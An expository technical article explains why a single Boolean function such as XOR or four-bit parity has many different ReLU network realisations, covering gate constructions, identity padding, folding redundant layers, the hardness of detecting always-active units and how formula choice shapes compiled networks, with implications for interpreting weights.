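# Why one Boolean function has many ReLU networks, and what that means for reading weights as programs

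## Boolean functions, ReLU networks and three senses of "the same function"

A Boolean function assigns 0 or 1 to every string of n bits. Logic gates and switching circuits compute such functions, and so does any yes-or-no test on yes-or-no data. A ReLU network is a neural network that computes weighted sums of real numbers, with a simple non-linear step between them. Since 0 and 1 are real numbers, a ReLU network can compute a Boolean function. Infinitely many ReLU networks compute any given Boolean function, and they can differ in their weights, number of units and number of layers.

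This redundancy matters to anyone trying to work out which program a trained network's weights carry out. If two networks give the same outputs but differ inside, nobody can tell from the outputs alone which one is running. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (a logic that allows truth values anywhere between 0 and 1), point out that the redundancy limits what anyone can infer about a network from its input–output function. It also bears on when two learned models are really distinct. For ReLU networks, "the same function" has three reasonable definitions, which are not equivalent.

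### Truth tables and formulas

When n = 2, the input is two bits, x and y. The four possible inputs are 00, 01, 10 and 11, and a truth table lists the function's value at each. In that order, AND has the values 0, 0, 0, 1 and OR has 0, 1, 1, 1. XOR, the "exclusive or", is 1 when exactly one bit is 1, so its values are 0, 1, 1, 0.

A truth table for n bits has 2^n rows, and each row can independently hold a 0 or a 1, so there are 2^(2^n) Boolean functions of n bits. That makes 4 for one bit (always 0, always 1, x itself, and NOT x), 16 for two bits, 256 for three, 65,536 for four and about 1.8 × 10^19 for six. The number is finite for any fixed n. These counts assume a full table. Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, also work with partial truth tables, where each missing row doubles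 the number of functions that fit.

A formula is an expression in variables and connectives such as AND, OR and NOT. Two formulas for XOR are

(x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y)

(x AND NOT y) OR (y AND NOT x)

and working through the four inputs gives 0, 1, 1, 0 for both. Every truth table has at least one formula. For each row that holds a 1, write the AND that picks out exactly that row, with a NOT in front of each variable that is 0 there, and join these pieces with OR. The second formula above comes from this procedure, and logicians call the resulting shape disjunctive normal form, or DNF. (If no row holds a 1, "x AND NOT x" will do.) Once a function has one formula it has infinitely many, since tacking "OR (x AND NOT x)" onto the end changes no value and anyone can do it again. So already in plain logic, before any network comes in, a finite stock of functions sits under an infinite stock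 of expressions for them.

### What a ReLU network computes

ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit", is the function ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. An affine layer takes a list of numbers v and returns Wv + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a list of constants called biases. Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a bias.

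A ReLU network alternates affine layers with ReLU. In Zhang and Bölcskei's definition, ReLU is applied to every coordinate after each affine layer except the last. One coordinate together with its ReLU is a hidden unit. The depth of the network is the number of affine layers, and its width is the number of units in the largest hidden layer. A network with a single hidden layer therefore has depth 2. Jurafsky and Martin count layers the same way in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2024), but Ghoukasian and Kratsios also count the input as a layer, so depths from different papers can differ by one. A realisation of a function is a particular network, with its shape and weights, that computes the function.

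ReLU is the only non-linear part of the network. Without it, the affine layers would collapse into one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is also a weighted sum. A ReLU network computes a continuous function made of flat pieces. For two inputs, the output is like the height of a folded sheet of paper above the (x, y) plane. Each unit in the first hidden layer can add a straight crease where its weighted sum crosses zero.

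### Gates for NOT, AND and OR

On bits, three small expressions are enough to build everything else:

NOT x = 1 − x

x AND y = ReLU(x + y − 1)

x OR y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

The NOT gate, 1 − x, is affine, so it needs no hidden unit. The AND gate, ReLU(x + y − 1), gives 1 when both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. The OR gate can be built from these two because "x or y" means the same as "not (not x and not y)". Substituting 1 − x and 1 − y into the AND gate gives ReLU((1 − x) + (1 − y) − 1) = ReLU(1 − x − y), and applying NOT to that gives the OR gate, 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y).

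| x | y | x + y − 1 | AND | 1 − x − y | ReLU(1 − x − y) | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The column for ReLU(1 − x − y) is the gate NOR, which gives 1 when neither bit is 1. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (Bates, 2026) builds simulated computers out of such gates. Its AND also works for k bits, by adding them up, subtracting k − 1 and applying ReLU. It puts a ReLU around NOT and OR as well, which has no effect on bits because the ReLU's input is never negative.

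Other gates also work. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) uses the minimum of the two inputs for AND and the maximum for OR, and small ReLU networks can compute both. The minimum and ReLU(x + y − 1) have the same truth table on bits, but at x = y = ½ the first is ½ and the second is 0.

### Three networks for XOR

XOR needs more than one unit. Jurafsky and Martin credit this result to Minsky and Papert, who proved it in 1969 for the perceptron, a unit that outputs 1 when its weighted sum is positive and 0 otherwise. The textbook explains that no straight line separates the inputs 01 and 10 from the inputs 00 and 11. The result can also be proved algebraically for both perceptrons and ReLU units. Let t₀₀, t₀₁, t₁₀ and t₁₁ be the unit's weighted sum, bias included, at the four inputs. Then t₀₀ + t₁₁ = t₀₁ + t₁₀, because both sides contain each weight once and the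 bias twice. In both kinds of unit, the output never falls as the weighted sum rises. For XOR, the output must be higher at 01 and 10 than at 00 and 11, so t₀₁ and t₁₀ must each be larger than both t₀₀ and t₁₁. This makes t₀₁ + t₁₀ larger than t₀₀ + t₁₁, which contradicts the equation. A negative weight after the unit reverses the inequalities, but the contradiction remains.

Two hidden units are enough, and there is more than one way to use them:

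A(x, y) = ReLU(x + y) − 2 ReLU(x + y − 1)

B(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x)

C(x, y) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) − ReLU(x + y − 1)

Network A is the example in Jurafsky and Martin, whose version has one more ReLU at the output. They take it from the deep-learning textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues. One can read the network as "OR minus AND". The unit ReLU(x + y) matches OR except when both bits are 1, where it gives 2. Subtracting ReLU(x + y − 1) once brings that 2 down to 1, which makes OR, and subtracting it again subtracts AND.

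Networks B and C come from a general recipe in Yang and colleagues, which turns any truth table into a network with one hidden layer. Each row of the table gets one hidden unit, with weight +1 for every bit that is 1 in that row, weight −1 for every bit that is 0, and a bias of 1 minus the number of ones. On the unit's own row, the weighted sum plus bias is 1. Each bit that differs from that row lowers the total by 1, so the ReLU gives 0 on all other rows. The output layer adds up the units for the rows where the function is 1. For two bits, the four units are ReLU(1 − x − y), ReLU(y − x), ReLU(x − y) and ReLU(x + y − 1). Network B computes XOR by adding the middle two, which corresponds to "x and not y, or y and not x". Network C adds the outer two, which gives 1 when the bits are equal, and subtracts the result from 1. This corresponds to "not (neither or both)".

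The next table gives the hidden values, in the order in which the units stand in the formulas, and the outputs.

| Input (x, y) | A hidden | A output | B hidden | B output | C hidden | C output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |

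The networks produce the same outputs from different hidden values. Jurafsky and Martin point out that A sends (0, 1) and (1, 0) to the same hidden point, which makes the last step easy. As a result, A's hidden layer no longer shows which of the two bits was 1. B keeps that information but loses the difference between (0, 0) and (1, 1). C merges the same pair as A, but at the point where both of its units are 0, so its output of 1 for that pair comes entirely from the final bias. Somebody who looked only at which units were active could easily conclude that C detects equal bits. That is true of its hidden layer, but the network outputs 1 when the bits differ.

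### Equal at the corners, equal on the square, equal everywhere

Zhang and Bölcskei call two networks equivalent over a set of inputs X if both give the same output at every point of X. For networks that compute Boolean functions, three choices of X come up often.

The smallest set of inputs is the corners, the 2^n points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. For n = 2 these are the corners of a square. The next is the solid cube (for n = 2, the solid square), which contains every point whose coordinates are between 0 and 1 inclusive. The largest is the whole space, including points with negative coordinates. Two networks that agree on the whole space also agree on the solid cube, and two that agree on the solid cube also agree at the corners. The converses are both false, and the XOR networks are counterexamples. In the table below, the last column is the textbook version of A, with the extra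 ReLU at the output.

| Point | A | B | C | A with output ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (½, ½) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.9, 0.9) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| (−1, 0) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| (2, 1) | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A and B are equal at the corners but differ on the solid square. A square sheet folded along either diagonal can have height 0 at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and height 1 at the other two corners. For A, the fold runs from (0, 1) to (1, 0) and forms a ridge of height 1. For B, it runs along the other diagonal and forms a valley of height 0. The two sheets have the same heights along the four edges of the square, but at every interior point A is higher by twice the distance to the nearest edge, a gap that reaches 1 at the centre.

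This gap has no consequences if the network receives only exact bits. It matters when an earlier layer supplies the inputs and outputs 0.9 instead of 1, or 0.1 instead of 0. At (0.1, 0.9), network A still outputs exactly 1, while B outputs 0.8. At (0.9, 0.9), only B gives the exact answer.

A and C are equal on the whole solid square. With s = x + y, both give s when s is between 0 and 1, and 2 − s when s is greater than 1. They differ only where s is negative. There, both units of A give 0, so A outputs 0, while C still gives s, which is −1 at (−1, 0). The textbook version of A differs from A where s is greater than 2, because its extra ReLU replaces negative outputs with 0.

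For equality everywhere, rescale one unit of A:

ReLU(x + y) − ½ ReLU(4x + 4y − 4)

The second unit's incoming weights and bias are four times their values in A, and its outgoing weight is a quarter of its value in A. Because ReLU(4t) = 4 ReLU(t), these changes cancel, so this network and A give the same output for every x and y, including points far from the square.

A truth table gives values only at the corners, so a network computes a Boolean function if it has the right values there. Yang and colleagues describe a looser convention, common in theoretical work, that counts any positive output as "yes" and any other output as "no". This replaces the equations at the corners with inequalities, which more networks satisfy. Even the exact version allows many different functions. For any real number t, the blend t·A + (1 − t)·B is a network with four hidden units. A and B have the same value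 at each corner, so the blend also computes XOR. Its output at the centre of the square is t, so each t gives a different function on the solid square. Each of these functions can be computed by infinitely many rescaled networks, all with the truth table 0, 1, 1, 0. Requiring a match with A on the whole plane would rule out B, C and every blend with t other than 1.

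## Extra layers that compute the identity

The XOR networks so far all have one hidden layer. Adding more is easy because a ReLU layer can copy its input. Identity padding means inserting layers that pass their input on unchanged, or transformed in a way that the next layer reverses. A plain copy is easy to spot in the weights, but a transformation that is later reversed can look like a real step of the computation.

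### Copies, sign pairs and skip connections

The outputs h of a hidden layer come from a ReLU, so none of them is negative and ReLU(h) = h. A ReLU layer inserted after it also outputs h if its weight matrix is the identity (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere) and its biases are zero. The next layer then receives the same input as before. Network A, which computes XOR as ReLU(x + y) − 2 ReLU(x + y − 1), has depth 2. Adding one such layer raises its depth to 3, and adding a hundred raises it to 102, without changing the output at any point of the plane.

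A single ReLU unit can't copy a negative value, but two units can copy any value, since z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) for every z. If z is −3, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives 3, and the difference is −3. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) uses this identity to replace linear units with pairs of ReLU units. A network needs such a pair at its raw inputs and after its last affine layer. At the output, a pair preserves network A's negative values, such as the −1 at (2, 1), while a single unit would replace them with 0, as the extra ReLU in the textbook version does. On the solid square, A's output always lies between 0 and 1, so one unit per added layer is enough there.

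Padding can also appear unintentionally. *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2024) compiles formulas into ReLU networks by replacing each connective with a small network. One example is, in Boolean terms, (x OR x) AND NOT y. The OR takes up a hidden layer that doesn't use y, but y must reach the AND together with the OR's result, so the compiled network carries y through that layer as ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y). On the solid square, ReLU(−y) is always 0. The network also ends in an affine layer that multiplies its input by 1.

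A skip connection makes padding even easier. It adds a block's input h to the block's output F(h), so the result is h + F(h), which is a copy of h when F(h) is zero. If F(h) = V ReLU(Uh + c), setting every entry of V to zero makes F(h) zero, whatever the weights U and biases c are.

A function that has a network of one depth therefore has a network of every greater depth. The row-by-row recipe from the previous section gives every truth table a network of depth 2, so every Boolean function has networks of every depth from 2 up. A network of depth 1 computes an affine function, and an affine function that takes only the values 0 and 1 at the corners depends on at most one bit. This leaves 2n + 2 functions at depth 1: two constants, n single bits and n negated bits. For two bits, that is 6 of the 16 Boolean functions. A network's depth is thus only an upper limit on the depth its function needs.

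### Units that contribute nothing

Units can also be added within a layer without changing the network's output. A dead unit outputs 0 on all the inputs considered. On the solid square, ReLU(x + y − 3) is dead, so it can have any outgoing weight. A unit whose outgoing weight is zero can compute anything. A unit can also be split into duplicates, so that −2 ReLU(x + y − 1) in network A becomes −0.5 ReLU(x + y − 1) − 1.5 ReLU(x + y − 1). Two copies of an unrelated unit can also cancel, as in 5 ReLU(x − y) − 5 ReLU(x − y). Both of these copies are active on half of the square and have large outgoing weights, so someone looking at activations or weight sizes would have reason to think they matter.

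Whole branches can be dead too. Adapted slightly, an example from Zhang and Bölcskei is

ReLU(x + y − 1) + ReLU(ReLU(y − x) + ReLU(x − y) − 1)

The first term is AND. The two inner units of the second term are the hidden units of XOR network B, and their sum is XOR on bits. That sum is the distance between x and y, which never exceeds 1 on the solid square, so the outer unit always gives 0 and the whole expression equals AND. In logical terms, the outer unit would be active only if "y and not x" and "x and not y" were both true, which is a contradiction. Somebody who found the two inner units and checked them on all four inputs would be right that the network computes XOR internally, but that XOR doesn't affect the output.

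### Padding in disguise

An extra layer can use any square weight matrix M that has no negative entries and has an inverse M⁻¹, a matrix that undoes it. Since h has no negative entries either, each entry of Mh is a sum of non-negative numbers, so ReLU(Mh) = Mh. If the next layer had weights W, changing them to WM⁻¹ makes it compute WM⁻¹Mh, which equals Wh.

For network A, h consists of h₁ = ReLU(x + y) and h₂ = ReLU(x + y − 1), and the output weights are (1, −2). Let M have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Its inverse has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). The inserted layer computes

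g₁ = ReLU(2h₁ + h₂)

g₂ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂)

and the new output weights are (1, −2) times M⁻¹. The first is 1·1 + (−2)·(−1) = 3 and the second is 1·(−1) + (−2)·2 = −5.

| Input (x, y) | h₁, h₂ | g₁, g₂ | 3g₁ − 5g₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1, 0 | 2, 1 | 6 − 5 = 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 2, 1 | 6 − 5 = 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2, 1 | 5, 3 | 15 − 15 = 0 |

The padded network equals A on the whole plane because h is never negative. But its last hidden layer no longer contains the AND unit h₂, which the reading "OR minus AND" relied on. The two units in that layer take the values 0, 2, 2, 5 and 0, 1, 1, 3 on the four inputs, and the output is three times the first minus five times the second. These numbers have no logical meaning beyond the choice of M, though a reader working backwards from the output could spend some time looking for one. Most other choices of M would have worked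 equally well.

The requirement that M have no negative entries is only there to keep the ReLU from cutting anything off. If the inputs are bounded, h is bounded, and a large enough bias does the same job for any M with an inverse. Suppose the inserted layer computes

g₁ = ReLU(1 − h₂)

g₂ = ReLU(2 − h₁)

so that M has the rows (0, −1) and (−1, 0) and the biases are 1 and 2. On the solid square h₁ is at most 2 and h₂ at most 1, so neither unit ever receives a negative input. The output becomes 2g₁ − g₂. On bits, g₁ is "not both" and g₂ is the number of zeros in the input, and twice the first minus the second gives 0, 1, 1, 0 as it should. This network also invites a reading of its own, quite different from "OR minus AND". Unlike the padding with non-negative M, it agrees with A only where x + y is at most 2. At (2, 1) both new units give 0, and so does the output, where A gives −1.

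All the units in these inserted layers are always active, meaning that the input to their ReLU is never negative on the inputs considered, so the layers behave as though they had no ReLU. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) describes how the weights of two consecutive linear layers can change without changing the function. The weights and biases of the first are multiplied by any invertible matrix, and the weights of the second by the matrix's inverse. An inserted layer has the same freedom as long as the change keeps it always active. For a layer of width k, this gives k² adjustable numbers for the matrix and k more for the biases.

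### Double negation

The smallest disguised padding has one unit:

ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x))

The expression ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) is "NOT NOT x" with a ReLU around each NOT, as in Bates's library of gates. It is also an instance of the construction with a bias, with M = −1 and a bias of 1. For x between 0 and 1, both 1 − x and x are nonnegative, so neither ReLU changes its input and the output is 1 − (1 − x) = x. For example, 0.3 becomes 0.7 and then 0.3 again. Outside that interval, the expression clips x to 0 or 1, giving 1 at x = 2 and 0 at x = −1. One hidden layer can compute the same function as ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

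Zhang and Bölcskei use this pair of networks, which differ in their number of hidden layers, to show that changes within a single layer cannot account for every case in which two ReLU networks compute the same function. They call the nesting "pseudo-deep" when no inner ReLU clips its input anywhere on the solid cube. A double negation, which logicians treat as redundant, can compile to an equally redundant layer, depending on the compiler. Their own compiler treats NOT as the affine expression 1 − x, so two NOTs in a row merge into the neighbouring weights and leave no extra layer.

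### Finding padding and folding it away

To remove padding, first bound the input of every unit over the inputs of interest. If no unit in a layer ever receives a negative input, the layer is affine there, and it merges with the affine layer that follows:

W′(Wh + b) + b′ = (W′W)h + (W′b + b′)

In *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020) call this folding and build it into an algorithm that also removes dead units and merges always-active units whose weights are linear combinations of one another's. They prove that the smaller network gives the same outputs on the chosen set of inputs.

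In the padded XOR network, h₁ lies between 0 and 2 on the solid square and h₂ lies between 0 and 1. So 2h₁ + h₂ lies between 0 and 5, h₁ + h₂ lies between 0 and 3, and the added layer is always active. Multiplying the output weights (3, −5) by M gives 3·2 − 5·1 = 1 and 3·1 − 5·1 = −2, which are A's original weights. The version with negative entries folds in the same way. Its output weights (2, −1) times its own M are again (1, −2), and the biases contribute 2·1 − 1·2 = 0. Every padding of A by an always-active layer folds back to the same network, whatever M is. Folding stops at A's own hidden layer, because x + y is never negative on the square but x + y − 1 is negative on part of it.

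On Boolean inputs, the padded units 2h₁ + h₂ and h₁ + h₂ have a minimum of exactly 0, at the input 00. The algorithm in Serra and colleagues (2020) requires a minimum strictly above 0, so taken literally it would leave this layer in place. The later definition in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (Serra, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) allows 0. The zero also matters for Zhang and Bölcskei's theorem on rewriting one network into another, which covers only "non-degenerate" networks. Their definition rules out units whose output is positive on the entire solid cube. Both new units output 0 at the corner 00, so the padded XOR network is non-degenerate and the theorem applies to it.

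Folding finds only layers in which the ReLU never changes its input, so it misses some superfluous layers even with perfect bounds. For example, compiling "x AND (y AND z)" gate by gate gives ReLU(x + ReLU(y + z − 1) − 1), which has two hidden layers. The inner ReLU does change its input when y and z are both 0, from −1 to 0. Yet on the solid cube the network equals ReLU(x + y + z − 2), which has one hidden layer, because whenever the inner ReLU's input is negative, the outer ReLU gives 0 with or without the inner one.

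### When cheap bounds fail

The bounds in the worked example come from interval arithmetic, which computes a unit's range from the ranges of the units that feed it, as though those units varied independently. The bounds are exact in the first hidden layer for the solid cube, because the input coordinates do vary independently. From the second hidden layer on, they can be inexact, because all the units in a layer depend on the same inputs. Zhang and Bölcskei note that such bounds can overestimate a unit's true range.

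Network B with a double negation shows the problem:

1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x))

The outer ReLU never changes its input, so the layer computes the identity. Since x − y and y − x are never both positive, the two inner units add up to the distance between x and y. That distance is at most 1 on the square, which keeps the outer unit's input between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic cannot show this, because it uses only the fact that each inner unit is between 0 and 1, and so it puts the outer unit's input between −1 and 1.

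Slightly tighter bounds settle this case. When t lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(t) is never above the line (t + 1)/2. Substituting x − y and y − x for t and adding the results gives 1, so the sum of the two inner units is at most 1, as required. CROWN, a standard bound-propagation method, uses straight-line bounds like this one, and *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) uses CROWN to find always-active and dead units with little computation. Such bounds can miss some always-active units, but they never wrongly identify a unit as always active.

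### What exact detection costs

To be certain, one has to find the true minimum and maximum of a unit's input. In 2020, Serra and colleagues did this unit by unit with mixed-integer programming, a form of optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each earlier unit gets a variable that is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if not, and a solver minimises and maximises the later unit's input.

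The 2021 paper replaces them with a single search. Two inputs are enough to show that a unit is neither always active nor dead, one that activates it and one that does not, but proving that it is always active requires accounting for every input. Serra and colleagues therefore first run the training data through the network to settle the easy cases, then search for inputs that put as many undecided units as possible into a state not yet seen. When the solver proves that no input can produce a new state, each unit still undecided must be either always active or dead. At the median, this was 83 times faster than their earlier method on networks for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 183 times faster on networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. It could handle networks with five hidden layers of 100 units within minutes.

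No method is likely to be fast in all cases. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* proves that deciding whether a unit is always active or dead is NP-hard, so a fast general method would also solve a large class of problems for which no fast method is known. The check is trivial in the first hidden layer but already hard in the second. The input to a unit in the second hidden layer is the output of a network with a single hidden layer, and *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that it is hard to decide whether such an output stays below a given number. This holds for any set of inputs with an interior, such as the solid cube.

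In practice, the amount of computation depends on how many units the quickly computed bounds leave undecided. An exact method that tries both states of each of U undecided units has to check up to 2^U cases (*Clip-and-Verify*, 2025), so each unit that better bounds can settle halves that maximum.

If only the corners matter, running all 2^n inputs shows whether a unit is always active, without any optimisation. This is easy for ten bits but infeasible for a hundred, and there is no general shortcut here either. Any formula F can be compiled into a network with an added unit whose input is ½ − F. That unit is active on every corner exactly when no assignment of bits makes F true, so a fast test for always-active units would solve satisfiability, which is NP-complete. The answer can also differ between the corners and the solid cube. For example, two ReLU units can compute |2x − 1|, and a further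 unit can take |2x − 1| − ½ as its input. That input is ½ when x is 0 or 1 but −½ at x = ½, so the unit is padding if only the truth table matters, but not if the whole interval does.

Serra and colleagues looked for removable units in networks that nobody had padded on purpose. They trained networks with two hidden layers on MNIST, 31 for each setting. Ordinary training left nothing to remove at any of the three widths they tried, but adding a penalty on the size of the weights made many units removable. At width 100, a light penalty let the algorithm delete about 19 units from the first hidden layer and 11 from the second, and these networks were at least as accurate as the ones trained without a penalty. Serra and colleagues did not expect entire layers to fold in trained networks unless the set of inputs was very small. That expectation is reasonable for images, but a Boolean function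 of a few variables does have a very small set of inputs, the corners of a cube.

### Residual networks and growing a trained network

In their 2015 paper on residual networks, Kaiming He and colleagues reasoned that a deeper network should fit its training data at least as well as a shallower one, because the extra layers could copy their input. But when they trained plain networks of different depths, the deeper ones fitted the training data worse. Training had failed to find a solution as good as the shallower network padded with copying layers. Their remedy was the skip connection, which adds a block's input to the output of its layers, so the block copies its input when those layers output zero.

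Net2Net, a method from the same year, uses padding on purpose. It enlarges a trained network by widening layers or inserting new ones, so that the larger network initially computes the same function as the smaller one. *Exact Network Surgery* (2026) notes that Net2Net's identity layers are exact for ReLU networks, but that normalisation layers, which rescale activations, make the match inexact.

The choice of padding affects further training. Two copies of a unit with equal outgoing weights receive equal gradients and would stay identical, so Net2Net adds a little noise to separate them. Zeroed blocks can also get stuck. A new unit's contribution is its outgoing weight times its activation, and the gradient for each factor is proportional to the other. If only the outgoing weight starts at zero, it changes first and the incoming weights follow, but if the activation is also zero, none of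 these weights change.

Zeroing the outgoing weights is therefore a common choice. *What Does Model Growth Really Add?* (2026) lists it as one of only two ways to add depth without changing the function at the start, and cites a 2025 application to lifelong learning, in which a model keeps learning new tasks. *GRAPE* (2026) uses it to widen residual networks step by step while training them to withstand adversarial inputs. Each widened network computes only approximately the same function as before, and the new channels start with random incoming weights. Other methods stack copies of existing layers, which changes the function, and rely on further training to repair it.

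*Quantifying Depth Sufficiency in Residual Neural Networks* (2026) tested whether a network that starts from a padded copy stays close to the old solution. It inserted blocks that preserved the function exactly into four residual networks for CIFAR-10, then continued training. The enlarged networks reached training losses close to those of the same architectures trained from scratch, and their test losses were generally a little lower. The padded start did no visible harm in this comparison, which covers only small networks and one dataset.

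## Different formulas for the same truth table

Padding makes a new network by adding to an existing one. Compiling a different formula for the same truth table can also produce a new network. Each truth table has many formulas, and two of them usually compile to networks with different shapes or weights.

### Which rewritings change the network

Redundant pieces such as "AND (x OR NOT x)" already give every truth table infinitely many formulas. Distribution changes a formula's structure more: "x AND (y OR z)" has the same table as "(x AND y) OR (x AND z)". With the gates from the first section, ReLU(x + y − 1) for AND and 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) for OR, these two formulas compile to

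ReLU(x − ReLU(1 − y − z))

1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x + y − 1) − ReLU(x + z − 1))

The first network has two hidden units and the second has three. They agree at all eight corners, but at (½, ½, ½) the first outputs ½ and the second outputs 0.

With the other gates that Yang and colleagues describe, the minimum for AND and the maximum for OR, distribution changes the network's shape but not its function, because min(x, max(y, z)) equals max(min(x, y), min(x, z)) for all real numbers. Adding "x OR NOT x" does change the function. The formula "y AND (x OR NOT x)" has the same truth table as y, but it compiles to min(y, max(x, 1 − x)), which is ½ at x = ½ and y = 1. With the first pair of gates, the OR becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − x − (1 − x)), which is always 1, so the network outputs y on the whole solid square.

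Any compiler with fixed gates for NOT and OR turns some pair of equivalent formulas into networks that differ between the corners. A compiled NOT is a continuous function that equals 1 at 0 and 0 at 1, so NOT c equals c at some point c in between. For the gate 1 − x, that point is ½. The formula "x OR x" has the same truth table as x, and "x OR NOT x" has the same table as the constant 1. At x = c, both OR networks compute "c OR c", which must equal c to match x and 1 to match the constant. Since c is less than 1, it can't equal both, so at least one of the two pairs differs at c.

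Some pairs of formulas do compile to the same network. "x AND y" and "y AND x" both become ReLU(x + y − 1), because the order of terms in a sum doesn't matter. With the gates from the first section, "x OR y" and "NOT (NOT x AND NOT y)" also give the same weights, because the OR gate was derived from that identity. Double negation also cancels if NOT is the affine expression 1 − x.

### A compiler in full

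Ghoukasian and Kratsios set out a complete compiler. Its input is a formula made of M parts joined by XOR, where each part is in disjunctive normal form (an OR of ANDs of variables and negated variables). Let s be the sum of a gate's r inputs. The gates are

AND: ReLU(s − r + 1) − ReLU(s − r)

OR: ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1)

XOR: ReLU(ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2) − …)

and the sum inside the XOR gate runs up to ReLU(s − r + 1), with alternating signs. The OR gate rises with s until s reaches 1 and then stays flat. The XOR gate zigzags, so it gives 0 when s is even and 1 when s is odd.

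For B input bits and P ANDs in total, the network has five layers after the input.

| Layer | Units | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2B | ReLU(x) and ReLU(1 − x) for each input bit x |
| 2 | 2P | the two units of each AND gate |
| 3 | 2M | the two units of each part's OR gate |
| 4 | M | the inner units of the XOR gate |
| 5 | 1 | the XOR gate's output |

The subtractions in the AND and OR gates need no extra layers, because the next layer's weights absorb them. Ghoukasian and Kratsios prove that the network matches the formula at every corner, but they don't assign a logical meaning to its values elsewhere.

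Some of this network is redundant from the start. Every unit in layer 1 is active throughout the solid cube, so the layer can be merged into layer 2. The second unit of each AND gate always outputs zero there because s never exceeds r. The AND gate from the first section omits this unit, but Ghoukasian and Kratsios keep it so that AND and OR follow the same template.

Three formulas for two-bit XOR show how the network depends on the formula.

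| Formula | M | P | Layer widths | Units | Output at (½, ½) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x AND NOT y) OR (NOT x AND y) | 1 | 2 | 4, 4, 2, 1, 1 | 12 | 0 |
| x XOR y | 2 | 2 | 4, 4, 4, 2, 1 | 15 | 1 |
| (x OR y) XOR (x AND y) | 2 | 3 | 4, 6, 4, 2, 1 | 17 | 1 |

On the solid square, the first network computes the same function as network B from the first section, and the other two compute the same function as network A. The last two agree because the compiled OR is the smaller of x + y and 1, and the compiled AND is the amount by which x + y exceeds 1, or 0 if it doesn't. Their sum is x + y, which is also the XOR gate's input when the formula is "x XOR y".

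The lookup construction in Yang and colleagues, the row-by-row recipe from the first section, starts from the truth table rather than a formula, so every formula for a given table leads to the same network. That network can be much larger than necessary. For the AND of 20 bits, it has 1,048,576 hidden units, one for each row, though all but one have an output weight of zero. The compiler of Ghoukasian and Kratsios produces 46 units from the obvious formula, and a single unit is enough to compute the function.

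Few functions have such short formulas. Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart (2025), in *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning*, also compile circuits gate by gate, and show that every Boolean function of B bits has a ReLU network of size on the order of 2^B. They call this nearly optimal for a typical function, citing a 1959 result that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates need about that many gates. Those gates take at most two inputs, but a ReLU unit can add up any number of bits at once, so the 1959 result does not directly limit ReLU networks.

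### Four-bit parity, four ways

The parity of four bits is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. With s as the sum of the bits, one network counts:

ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 2) − 2 ReLU(s − 3)

As s goes from 0 to 4, this gives 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. It is the XOR gate above without its outer ReLU.

The lookup recipe gives a second network, with one unit for each of the eight rows where parity is 1. The unit for row 1000 is ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃ − x₄), and the unit for row 1110 is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₄ − 2).

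A third network is a tree of two-bit XORs, A(A(x₁, x₂), A(x₃, x₄)), where A(u, v) = ReLU(u + v) − 2 ReLU(u + v − 1).

The fourth repeats a "tent map", which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0:

T(t) = 2 ReLU(t) − 4 ReLU(t − ½)

The network computes T(T(s/4)). For s from 0 to 4, s/4 takes the values 0, ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. The first T turns these into 0, ½, 1, ½ and 0, and the second turns those into 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0. Each T folds the interval in half, so numbers equally far from the middle get the same value. Ghoukasian and Kratsios adapt this construction from Telgarsky and prove that it works for any number of bits with layers at most two units wide.

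The table leaves out the outer ReLU that Ghoukasian and Kratsios put around each XOR gate and each tent map, since that ReLU never changes its input on the solid cube.

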